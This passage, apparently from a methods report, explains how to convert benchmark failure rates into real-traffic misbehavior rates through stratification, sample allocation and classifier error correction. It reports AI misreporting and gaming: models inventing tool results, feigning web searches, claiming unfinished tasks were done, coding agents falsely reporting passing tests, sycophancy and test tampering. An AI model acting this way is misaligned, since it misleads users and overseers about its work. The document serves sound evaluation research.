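The model is old, so the numbers only illustrate the method. On the benchmark, it did about equally well on sexual content and on violence. After weighting, sexual content comes out more than eight times as common. (The figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in its main text, for Claude 3 Haiku, has the results for these two categories the wrong way round.)

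Yu and colleagues write that the conversion preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, because every model's rate is multiplied by the same share, but not for the total. With the four categories weighted equally, Claude 3 Opus failed to refuse 14.9% of prompts and Meta's Llama 3 8B failed to refuse 17.1%. When the categories are weighted by their shares of WildChat traffic and added up, the failures make up 2.0% of traffic for Opus and 1.4% for Llama. The ranking reverses because Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests.

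### Selection inside a stratum

Weighting by category corrects for how often a topic comes up, but not for how the prompts within the topic were chosen. AIR-Bench prompts differ from what most people write when they mention a topic such as violence to a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues wanted each prompt to make its risky intention clear. They then rewrote prompts in uncommon dialects or added appeals to authority to make them more effective against models with safety training.

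GPT-5.1 failed on 14.5% of the challenging prompts about violence. Multiplying that rate by violence's 0.79% share of WildChat gives 115 failures per 100,000 turns, ten times the observed 11.3. For sexual content, the same calculation reduces the estimate from about 125 times the observed rate to about seven times. Weighting by topic therefore removes most of the error for both topics and nearly all of the difference in error between them. The remaining factor of seven to ten probably comes largely from selection within each topic, although ChatGPT users may also raise these topics less often than WildChat users did, and OpenAI may define the categories differently.

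The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A model may refuse a request with an obviously bad purpose more reliably than a vague one, because the purpose is easier to recognize. Measuring the difference would require a large public collection of real adversarial traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

A non-refusal also isn't always a harmful answer. The AIR-Bench grader gives 1 for a refusal, 0 for help with the risky request and 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive reply. Only a 1 counts toward the refusal rate, so an evasive reply counts as a non-refusal even if it doesn't help the user. Zeng and colleagues add that refusing everything may not be ideal, since safety requirements differ between uses. The 1.0% for sexual content is thus an estimate of how often users would ask for such content and not get a refusal, and some of the answers it includes would break no rule.

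The stratum also has to cover the same kinds of requests in the test and in the traffic. WildChat's shares come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which has separate categories for harassment (0.70% of the traffic) and hate (0.14%). Yu and colleagues use only the hate share. A benchmark category called hate and toxicity presumably includes harassing requests too, so its share could be up to six times as large.

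Finally, WildChat contains older traffic, collected from April 2023 to May 2024 through a free service that required no account. Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may have attracted more toxic use. The moderation tool flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user turns, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Older conversations can still help predict failure rates. When Williams and colleagues had newer models answer WildChat conversations, the failure rates they predicted for ChatGPT were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

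### Finer strata

An evaluator can reduce selection within a stratum by splitting it. Suppose a tenth of violence-related turns in deployment ask for help in planning violence and the rest concern fiction or news, while in the test the proportions are reversed. A model fails on 16% of the planning requests and 1% of the others. Its raw failure rate on the test is 14.5%, and with violence at 0.79% of traffic, the estimate is 115 failures per 100,000 turns. Weighting the two groups by their shares of traffic lowers the failure rate for violence-related turns to 2.5% and the estimate to 20 per 100,000.

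The split removes a hidden bias but leaves fewer prompts in each group, which makes the estimate visibly less certain. If the test has 300 prompts on violence, only 30 of them concern fiction or news, and the model will usually pass all 30. At 95% confidence, passing all 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, which would add 68 failures per 100,000 turns. The evaluator also needs a more detailed classifier and more labeled conversations to find out how violence-related traffic divides between the two groups.

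Real benchmarks show large differences within categories. Zeng and colleagues found that, within the self-harm category, models were less likely to refuse requests about cutting than requests about suicide or eating disorders. The benchmark's successor, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), gives Claude Haiku 4.5 an average safety score of 0.50 on erotic content, 0.86 on adult content, and 1.00 on both non-consensual nudity and monetized sexual content. If these four groups are weighted equally, the model falls 0.16 short of a perfect score. If 80% of sexual requests in a product concerned erotic content and the rest adult content, the shortfall would be 0.43.

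For each of the 335 narrowest categories, the sample behind these scores has only two prompts, each in four languages, for a total of eight. A model that passes all eight could still fail on up to 31% of such prompts, a limit calculated as if translations of the same prompt were independent.

Splitting traffic into finer strata can't help when something outside the model determines the result. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 1.00 in *AIR-BENCH Live* because their providers' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The failure rate is therefore zero in every stratum, so the weighted rate is zero whatever share of traffic each stratum gets. That estimate applies only to products with the same filter in front of the model.

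### Contexts with no known trigger

Most traffic contains no known trigger, so even a tiny failure rate there can contribute more to the natural rate than all other traffic combined. In the earlier example with ordinary, borderline and provocative prompts, the ordinary ones form stratum 0. Even if the model passes all 100 of them, stratum 0 could still add up to 2.9 percentage points to the natural rate at the 95% confidence limit, nearly 60 times the 0.05 points that the other two strata contribute together.

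To lower the limit for stratum 0 to 0.05 percentage points, the evaluator would need about 5,900 ordinary prompts without a single failure. Since the model fails on 0.02% of ordinary prompts, a sample of that size would be free of failures less than a third of the time. More adversarial prompts would not help, because they all belong to other strata.

Tunctürk and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale. They had three models read hazard statements from chemical-safety pages, and divided the substances into those with one statement and those with several. On substances with one statement, no model failed in about 20 runs, yet the upper estimates of the failure rate ranged from 8% to 14%. These runs covered two substances, repeated ten times each, and Tunctürk and colleagues warn that their intervals are probably too narrow.

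Stratum 0 belongs in the estimate even though nobody has a test for it. The four categories in the AIR-Bench calculation make up at most 6.9% of WildChat, so at least 93% of the traffic has no conditional rate. If a model failed on one in 1,000 of those turns, that would add 93 failures per 100,000 turns, about three quarters of the figure for violence.

Stratum 0 also contains failures nobody has thought of yet. GPT-5.1 introduced a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. No test designer could have listed the trigger before anyone knew of the behavior. According to Williams and colleagues, it reached 35.2 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic, three times GPT-5.1's rate for violence.

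### Overlapping triggers

The formula requires each context to be in exactly one stratum, but one turn can contain several triggers. Suppose users push back in 5% of turns and say they are upset in 2%, including 1% of turns in which they do both. A model is sycophantic in 10% of turns with pushback alone, 5% with distress alone and 40% with both. The correct total for these turns is:

4% × 10% + 1% × 5% + 1% × 40% = 0.85%

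An evaluator who tests each trigger separately and weights its misbehavior rate by the trigger's full prevalence gets 5% × 10% + 2% × 5% = 0.6%. This is too low because the test never combined the triggers. Another evaluator might measure the misbehavior rates on all traffic with pushback (16%) and all traffic with distress (22.5%). Weighting these by prevalence gives 5% × 16% + 2% × 22.5% = 1.25%, which is too high because it counts the turns with both triggers twice.

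Making every combination of triggers a separate stratum solves the problem, but the number of strata doubles with each added trigger. Two triggers make four strata, including the one with neither, and ten make 1,024. A simpler method is to rank the triggers and assign each turn to the highest-ranked one it contains. With pushback ranked first, the strata here are pushback (5%), distress without pushback (1%) and everything else. One in five test prompts in the pushback stratum should also express distress, as in traffic. Otherwise the test prompts won't be representative of the traffic in that stratum.

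The WildChat shares probably overlap as well. The moderation tool's five categories add up to 7.61%, but the tool flagged only 6.05% of user turns. Zhao and colleagues don't specify in their table what the percentages measure, but if they are shares of user turns, some turns have more than one label. Adding the products for different categories would then count some failures twice.

### Longer chains of factors

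Some analysts multiply more than two factors to get from a test result to a consequence. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a company that runs a chatbot:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users with ten queries each |
| Share that are jailbreaks seeking copyrighted material | 1% | All jailbreaks in WildChat |
| Failure rate on such queries | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench |
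| Chance that a failure leads to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | 3,944 US lawsuits and about 2 million takedown notices a year |
| Loss per case | $31,591 | Court awards from 2011 to 2020 |

The product is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power or half-power of ten and get $10,000. They offer this figure as an illustration of the method rather than a prediction.

The second factor should be the share of queries that are jailbreaks, multiplied by the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright. Yu and colleagues had no figure for the share that concern copyright, so they used all jailbreaks. If one jailbreak in 100 seeks copyrighted material, the cost falls to about $140. The true share may well be small, since about two thirds of the jailbreaks they counted were copies of prompts named Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan. But they point out that people can also ask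 for copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

The calculation has three other problems. The enforcement ratio starts from takedown notices, so it omits the chance that a rights holder notices the model's output. The 1% is the number of jailbreak prompts per conversation, but the calculation multiplies it by queries. Dividing by WildChat's 2.6 million turns would give 0.37%. Finally, $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread the paper gives, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high.

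When factors are independent and their errors are small, the squares of their relative errors add up to the square of the product's relative error. Multiplying a share known to within 30% by a conditional rate known to within 20% gives a product known to within about 36%. For large errors, the same rule applies to the errors in the factors' logarithms. Five factors that could each be off by a factor of three give a product that could be off by a factor of about 12, or by a factor of 243 if all five err in the same direction.

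The error in a sum over strata depends on the absolute error in each stratum's contribution, so a stratum that contributes little can have a very uncertain rate without changing the total much. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's measured non-refusal rate for self-harm was 0%. The published rates for that category suggest a set of about 90 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 3.3%. If self-harm made up 0.05% of traffic, that would add fewer than 2 non-refusals per 100,000 turns.

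The shares are uncertain too. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of uses would involve substances with a single hazard statement. When they let that share range from 5% to 35%, the interval for the failure rate of their combined system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty still came from the small number of tests.

### Dividing the test effort

An evaluator who wants the most precise natural rate from a fixed number of prompts should give each stratum a number proportional to p_k × s_k, where s_k is the standard deviation of outcomes in the stratum. For passes and failures, s_k is √(m_k(1 − m_k)). *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule to Neyman's 1934 paper on probability sampling. These are the results for 1,000 prompts in the three-type example:

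| Division | Ordinary | Borderline | Provocative | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 100 | 300 | 600 | 0.14 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.08 |
| In proportion to traffic | 989 | 10 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neyman's rule | 883 | 88 | 29 | 0.05 |

Neyman's rule allocates nearly nine tenths of the prompts to the stratum where the model almost never fails. The sample includes 29 provocative prompts, 29 times as many as proportional allocation would include. The standard error is still 0.05 percentage points, which is large next to a natural rate of 0.07%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that rate would take about 51,000 prompts.

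The gain is usually smaller when failures are common. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports an experiment on exam questions, grouped by how uncertain a smaller model was about its answers. Dividing the sample equally or proportionally among the groups gave about 91% of the squared error of plain random sampling, and an approximation of Neyman's rule gave about 84%, compared with 36% for Neyman's rule in the three-type example.

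The evaluator needs the standard deviations before testing to apply the rule. *TS-Neyman* points out that in practice they must learn them from the same samples used for the estimate, deciding step by step where to test next. This is risky when failures are rare. A pilot test of 100 ordinary prompts will usually show no failures, so the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the rule would assign no further prompts to the stratum that needs them most. Adding half a failure to each stratum's count before calculating the standard deviation prevents this.

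Past a certain point, measuring the groups' shares of traffic is more useful than running more tests. From the original test's 600 provocative prompts, the evaluator can estimate the model's failure rate on such prompts to within about 6% of its value. But 10,000 labeled turns of traffic would contain only about ten provocative ones, so the estimate of their share would be uncertain by about 32% of its value. To estimate the share as precisely as the failure rate, the evaluator would have to label about 260,000 turns.

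## Measuring how often triggers occur in real traffic

Estimating precisely how often a rare trigger occurs requires hundreds of thousands of turns, which most evaluators can't read. Instead, they draw a random sample of traffic, label it with a language model, check some of the labels by hand, and correct the count for the model's errors. The correction is often small for a common trigger, but for a rare one it can be ten times as large as the prevalence.

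### Defining the trigger and choosing the unit

The evaluator first needs a definition of the trigger that two people would apply the same way. "User pushback" is too vague because it could mean disputing a correct answer or reporting that the code crashed, and only the first tests for sycophancy. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, sorts pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. OpenAI publishes the full instructions given to the labeling model for Signals, its public dataset on ChatGPT use. To identify work-related messages, the model answers a yes-or-no question and is given one example of each answer: a request to rewrite an HR complaint (yes) and a question about whether ice reduces pimples (no).

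Two people then label the same contexts independently. For a rare trigger, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because two labelers who each mark 0.1% of contexts at random will agree on 99.8% of them. The share of contexts marked by both labelers, out of those marked by at least one, is more informative.

A model can't reliably get a label right if people can't agree on it. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled 100 cases in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the problem was resolved, but only 65% of the time on its cause. The labeling model matched their final labels 96% of the time on resolution and 72% on cause.

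The unit of the prevalence must match the unit of the natural rate. Converting message labels into conversation labels can introduce errors in either direction. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, gives each conversation the most common intent label among its user messages. That works for describing a conversation's main purpose, but it would miss a user who pushes back once in ten messages. Counting every conversation with at least one flagged message can instead overstate prevalence. A model that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag nearly 10% of ten-message conversations that contain no trigger, assuming its errors are independent.

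The sample must also be random over the chosen unit. Suppose nine conversations have two messages each and no pushback, and a tenth has 82 messages, half of which contain pushback. Pushback then occurs in 41% of messages, but picking a random conversation and then a random message from it would give 5% on average. OpenAI used to sample this way and now samples messages directly, which changed some of the shares it reports, according to its *Download data and methodology*.

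### Correcting the count for labeling errors

Two probabilities describe how well a classifier detects a trigger. Its sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags a context containing the trigger. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it leaves a context without the trigger unflagged. If the prevalence is p, the share of traffic that the classifier flags is:

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

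Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on medical screening:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a trigger occurs in 0.1% of turns, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Then 100 of every 100,000 turns contain the trigger. The classifier flags 90 of these and 999 of the other 99,900, or 1.09% of all turns. About 92% of its flags are false. The correction recovers the true prevalence, since (0.0109 − 0.01) / 0.89 is about 0.1%.

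However, this correction only works if the evaluator knows the specificity almost exactly. If they believe it is 98.9%, the corrected estimate is slightly negative, which they would report as zero. If they believe it is 99.1%, the estimate is 0.21%. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If they believe it is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate is 0.11%. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, the evaluator would have to label about 38,000 trigger-free turns by hand.

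Most studies use far fewer labeled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to judge whether two reviewers' remarks on a scientific paper are similar. The classifier correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so the study sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. But with only 94 pairs, the true false-positive rate could be between about 1% and 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the study draws new values of sensitivity and specificity in each of the 10,000 resamples it uses to calculate its intervals.

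The correction is easier to trust when what is being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) checked AI agent add-ons for security vulnerabilities, using a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the correction changed this to 26.5% because missed cases and false flags almost canceled out. If only 1% had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged about 6.6%.

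Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty from the hand-labeled data. It starts from this variance:

variance of p ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of turns the classifier labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labeled turns without and with the trigger. In the example, if n is 100,000, m₀ is 2,000 and m₁ is 200, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, two and a half times the prevalence. The specificity term accounts for 98% of the variance, so labeling more traffic with the classifier would barely reduce the standard error. Lee and colleagues suggest hand-labeling a small pilot set and then choosing m₀ and m₁ to make the interval as short as possible. For a trigger this rare, nearly all the remaining hand labels should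 go to trigger-free turns.

Even then, the classifier may not be worth using this way. For a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the evaluator would have to hand-label about 1.25 million trigger-free turns for the correction, but only about 100,000 random turns to count triggers directly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the prevalence in a random hand-labeled sample according to how the classifier's flag rate there differs from its flag rate in the rest of the traffic. This method doesn't require the classifier's specificity, but in the example it would reduce the variance of the hand count by at most about 7%, because so few flagged turns contain triggers.

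Reading the flagged turns requires far fewer hand labels than the correction. Of the 1,089 flagged turns in the example, 90 contain the trigger, so the classifier found triggers in about 0.09% of all turns. To look for triggers it missed, the evaluator can read 3,000 random unflagged turns. If none contains the trigger, its prevalence among unflagged turns is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, and its overall prevalence is between roughly 0.07% and 0.21%. This takes about 4,100 hand labels, while the correction used 38,000 and left a range from zero to 0.21%.

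Tang and colleagues used a second model pass for most of this checking. The first pass flagged 29,896 episodes in which an agent's work conflicted with what the developer had asked for or wanted. The second pass rejected 46% of them, often because the developer had never complained or the log lacked the necessary context. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

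### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in the hand-labeled set and in traffic. The trigger can be more common in the hand-labeled set, since sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence. Precision, the share of flagged turns that actually contain the trigger, falls as the trigger gets rarer. The classifier in the example has a precision of 99% on a set where half the turns contain the trigger, but only 8% in traffic. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) tested OpenAI's grading models on a set in which problematic behavior was more common than in production, and precision measured on such a set doesn't apply to production traffic.

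Error rates also vary by topic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how concerning conversations were. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, but 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If the hand-labeled set contains more such confusing cases than traffic does, the measured specificity will be too low, and so will the corrected prevalence. The safest choice is to draw the trigger-free turns at random from the traffic.

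The same formula corrects a misbehavior grader's output, with failures in place of triggers. GPT-5.1's 11.3 unsafe answers on violence per 100,000 turns are even rarer than the trigger in the example, so an evaluator would need to know the grader's specificity even more precisely. An evaluator can reuse a grader's error rates for a new model only if they are the same on both models' replies, which is doubtful if the new model fails in new ways. A classifier for triggers in users' messages is less affected, although users may also write differently to a new model.

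No correction can help if the classifier never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 test conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. With a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, the formula gives zero divided by zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model noted a suspected bug in 125, but it had no category for mistakes with the cart or with confirming an order, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use these scores.

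### Who is missing from the traffic data

A developer's own logs come closest to the deployment distribution, but the samples developers analyze leave out many users. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers individual ChatGPT accounts and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use because it excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. The 2024 and 2025 data also exclude people who opted out of having their messages used for training, users who report being under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts probably lowers the measured prevalence of requests for disallowed content, because such requests can get an account banned. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's original usage study also excluded people who weren't logged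 in.

The public Signals data has too little detail to measure rare triggers. It comes from 100,000 messages a month, so a trigger that occurs in 0.01% of messages would appear in only about ten of them. OpenAI also adds random noise to protect privacy. The published categories describe topics, work and what users want from the chatbot, so an outsider can't look up how often users push back.

Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups. Clio assigned the right category to 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. The published usage results exclude Team, Enterprise and API customers. They also omit groups with too few accounts or conversations, to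 protect privacy, so people may use Claude in ways that the results don't show. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviors.

Outside researchers can apply their own definitions to public logs, but the users in those logs are unusual. WildChat's users, for example, all agreed to share their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations. About 67% had no more than two user turns, and 3% were a single greeting. WildChat therefore contains few triggers that build up over long conversations. It also contains few that involve tools. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. Tamkin and colleagues found that it contains more conversations in which people test a model's abilities and limits, while WildChat has many requests for image-generation prompts.

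Cleaning the data also changes the mix of conversations. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, took one English-language WildChat conversation per IP address and removed conversations that began with the same 20 characters as another. This keeps a few heavy users from dominating the results, but the resulting rates are no longer shares of traffic. An evaluator who wants a natural rate per turn should keep the repeats, because the model has to answer those too.

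For coding agents, SWE-chat has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool and chose to publish their logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AgentLogs* (2026) doesn't depend on volunteers and contains 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, in which GitHub's cloud agent worked on popular public repositories. Neither dataset covers companies' private code.

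### Published prevalence figures

The best-known figures for rare triggers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table adds figures on more common triggers from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and from Baumann and colleagues.

| Trigger | Prevalence | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
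| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | ChatGPT messages | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | ChatGPT messages | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | ChatGPT messages | OpenAI |
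| Request for personal guidance | About 6% | Claude.ai conversations, filtered for unique users | Anthropic |
| Pushback when asking for relationship guidance | 21% | Conversations on that topic | Anthropic |
| Pushback when asking for other personal guidance | 15% | Conversations on those topics | Anthropic |
| Pushback against a coding agent | About 46% | User prompts in Claude Code sessions | Baumann and colleagues |

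A share of users converts to a share of messages as follows:

share of messages = share of users × (trigger messages per affected user / messages per average user)

The Fuqua School of Business paper *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports that more than 700 million people sent over 18 billion messages a week in 2025, or about 26 each. OpenAI's figures for psychosis or mania (0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages) then imply that an affected user sends about 3.7 messages a week that show signs of either. Because OpenAI rounds the message share to 0.01%, the true number could be between about 1.8 and 5.5. An evaluator who mistook the 0.07% of users for a share of messages would overestimate the trigger's contribution to a per-turn rate by a factor of seven.

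The share of users also depends on the length of the period measured. More people will send at least one such message over a year than in any given week, but the share of messages may not change. For suicide, the two shares can't be compared this way because OpenAI's user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also covers implicit signs.

OpenAI calls these figures its best current estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It does not publish uncertainty intervals or its classifiers' error rates. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a classifier with a specificity of 99.99% would produce about as many false flags as there are real cases.

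The stratified formula can combine such a prevalence with a test result to give a rough natural rate. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the updated GPT-5 gave disallowed answers to 7.4% of test prompts on mental health. Multiplying that rate by a prevalence of 0.01% of messages gives about 0.7 disallowed answers per 100,000 messages. The true rate is probably lower, because the test prompts were challenging.

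Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback, the trigger here, occurs in about 16% of guidance conversations when weighted by topic, so these rates imply that about 10% of all guidance conversations are sycophantic. Anthropic reports 9%, a small gap that rounding alone doesn't explain, and warns that its automated graders may miscategorize conversations. Although pushback doubles the rate, these numbers imply that nearly three quarters of sycophantic conversations contain no pushback, so a test that covered only pushback would miss most of them.

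The 46% for coding agents is higher partly because it includes failure reports, which don't test for sycophancy. The figure also changed as the dataset grew, and Tang and colleagues quote 41% from an earlier release.

None of these studies measures how often users give agents impossible tasks, the trigger for much reward hacking. In the closest measurement, a labeling model rated the success of 12.5% of SWE-chat sessions below 50 out of 100. A low rating doesn't mean that the task was impossible, since the most common problems among the 50 lowest-rated sessions were users stopping the agent early and agents doing something unrelated to the request. An agent that cheated convincingly on an impossible task might also get a high rating. If 10% of all sessions failed completely and left no log, including them would raise the share below 50 to about 21%. AgentLogs records the prompts, the agent's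 steps and the failed runs, so researchers could use it to count impossible tasks directly, at least for public code.

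## Why triggers can be rarer or commoner than test designers assume

Test designers seldom measure how often a trigger occurs before they write scenarios around it, so they can overestimate or underestimate its frequency. A scenario that needs four unusual circumstances may almost never come up, while a simple trigger such as a failed tool call may come up several times in one task. An evaluator who uses the wrong prevalence will get the wrong natural rate, even if the measured rate of misbehavior given the trigger is exact.

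*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, extrapolates from its test prompts to everyday traffic without estimating how common such prompts are there. In its dataset, 18.78% of replies passed the study's overall check but scored high for sycophancy. The study applies this share to the traffic of a widely used model and arrives at tens of millions of such replies a day. This figure is right only if ordinary messages provoke sycophancy as often as the test prompts do, and two of the seven prompt categories consist of users looking for personal validation.

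Anthropic's figures for real conversations suggest a much lower rate. About 6% of conversations asked Claude for guidance, and Claude flattered the user in 9% of those, or about 0.5% of all conversations. The comparison is loose because the models, graders and units differ. Claude may also flatter people who ask about other things, such as their writing, and the 0.5% doesn't include those cases.

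### Scenarios that need several unusual conditions

Designers can make a failure more likely by adding conditions to a scenario, but each condition also makes the scenario rarer. For example, an agent might tamper with a test when it has a tight deadline, can't pass the test honestly, has permission to edit the test file and knows that nobody will review its changes. If each condition holds in 5% of tasks, independently of the others, all four hold in 0.05⁴ of tasks, or about 6 in a million. An agent that tampers with the test half the time in this scenario would do so in about 3 of every million tasks.

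Real conditions are seldom independent, since teams in a hurry may also skip reviews. If 5% of tasks have a tight deadline, and each of three further conditions holds in 30% of the tasks that meet the earlier ones, the full scenario occurs in 1,350 of every million tasks, more than 200 times the 6 in a million expected if the conditions were independent and each held in 5% of tasks. Conditions can also exclude each other. For example, if a company reviews every change made by an agent that may edit tests, no task combines permission to edit tests with a lack of review. Counting the whole combination in traffic is therefore safer than multiplying separate prevalences. But if the combination occurs in only 6 of every million tasks, a random sample of 100,000 tasks would contain no example more than half the time.

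Many coding tasks also have no automatic check for the agent to cheat, though most reward-hacking tests depend on one. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users' most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts). They asked for new code in 12.1% of prompts and debugging in another 12.1%, and asked for tests less often. An agent can still cheat when asked to explain code, for example by describing a file it never opened, but a benchmark built around test suites doesn't measure that.

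Sycophancy tests also tend to use unusual prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy on 20 harmless but leading questions. The questions had to be leading because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of getting a sycophantic reply, and checking the estimates by direct sampling would then have taken too many samples.

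### Test prompts that don't resemble real requests

Test prompts may not resemble users' prompts even when they cover the same topic. In Kaur's July 2026 comparison, prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Part of this gap reflects how varied real traffic is. Questions about recipes and spreadsheets are both ordinary, but they also have little in common. Kaur also calculated distances between whole sets of prompts, and these were about as large between the two benchmarks (0.014 to 0.022) as between the benchmarks and the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). The comparison therefore supports the claim that neither benchmark represents ordinary use, but it can't show how rare the benchmarks' triggers are.

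It also leaves out real attacks, so AdvBench prompts could be very rare in a homework helper's traffic but fairly common in traffic to a chatbot that attackers often target.

### Milder triggers in ordinary use

A designer who combines four conditions doesn't know whether the model needed all four to fail. In the tampering example, at least two of the conditions hold in 1.4% of tasks, which is more than 2,000 times the share that meets all four. If the agent cheats in only 0.5% of these tasks, that still produces 70 cases per million, compared with 3 per million from the full scenario. The designer can check whether fewer conditions are enough by removing them one at a time and measuring how far the failure rate falls.

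Everyday deception is more common than a test set full of elaborate scenarios would suggest. Williams and colleagues report how often GPT-5.4 misled ChatGPT users in different ways:

| Behavior | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 322 |
| Claiming to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 247 |
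| Misstating or inventing tool results | 207 |
| Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 35 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8 |
| All eleven categories of disallowed content together | At most 312 |

Fabricated facts outnumber failures in all the disallowed-content categories combined. The forms of deception also differ in frequency by a factor of almost 40, so an evaluator can't use the prevalence of one form to estimate that of another.

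Sheahan describes failures like these in ordinary conversations, where the users weren't trying to make the model fail. One user had felt an earthquake and asked where its epicenter was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named a different earthquake and insisted on its answer when the user objected. Another user waited for hours because the model had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do. It later contradicted itself about its progress.

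Coding agents also mislead users during routine work. Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their work in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes in which that work conflicted with what the developer wanted, or about 18 cases per 100 sessions. Typically, the agent said that a test, upload or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. The count omits false claims that no developer noticed, but it includes honest mistakes. Severe cases are much rarer, at about 2% of sessions in Transluce's study.

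Tool failures are another everyday trigger. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected failures often induce misaligned behavior, so when they simulate an agent's work, they try to reproduce the service outages and connection problems from the original run. A test environment in which every tool works would leave this trigger out.

A one-sided story may be enough to trigger sycophancy. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In the relationship conversations, Claude had only the user's account and often agreed that the other person was in the wrong. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, fewer than the 25% that were sycophantic, so at least some of the sycophancy occurred without pushback.

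### Exposure over long tasks

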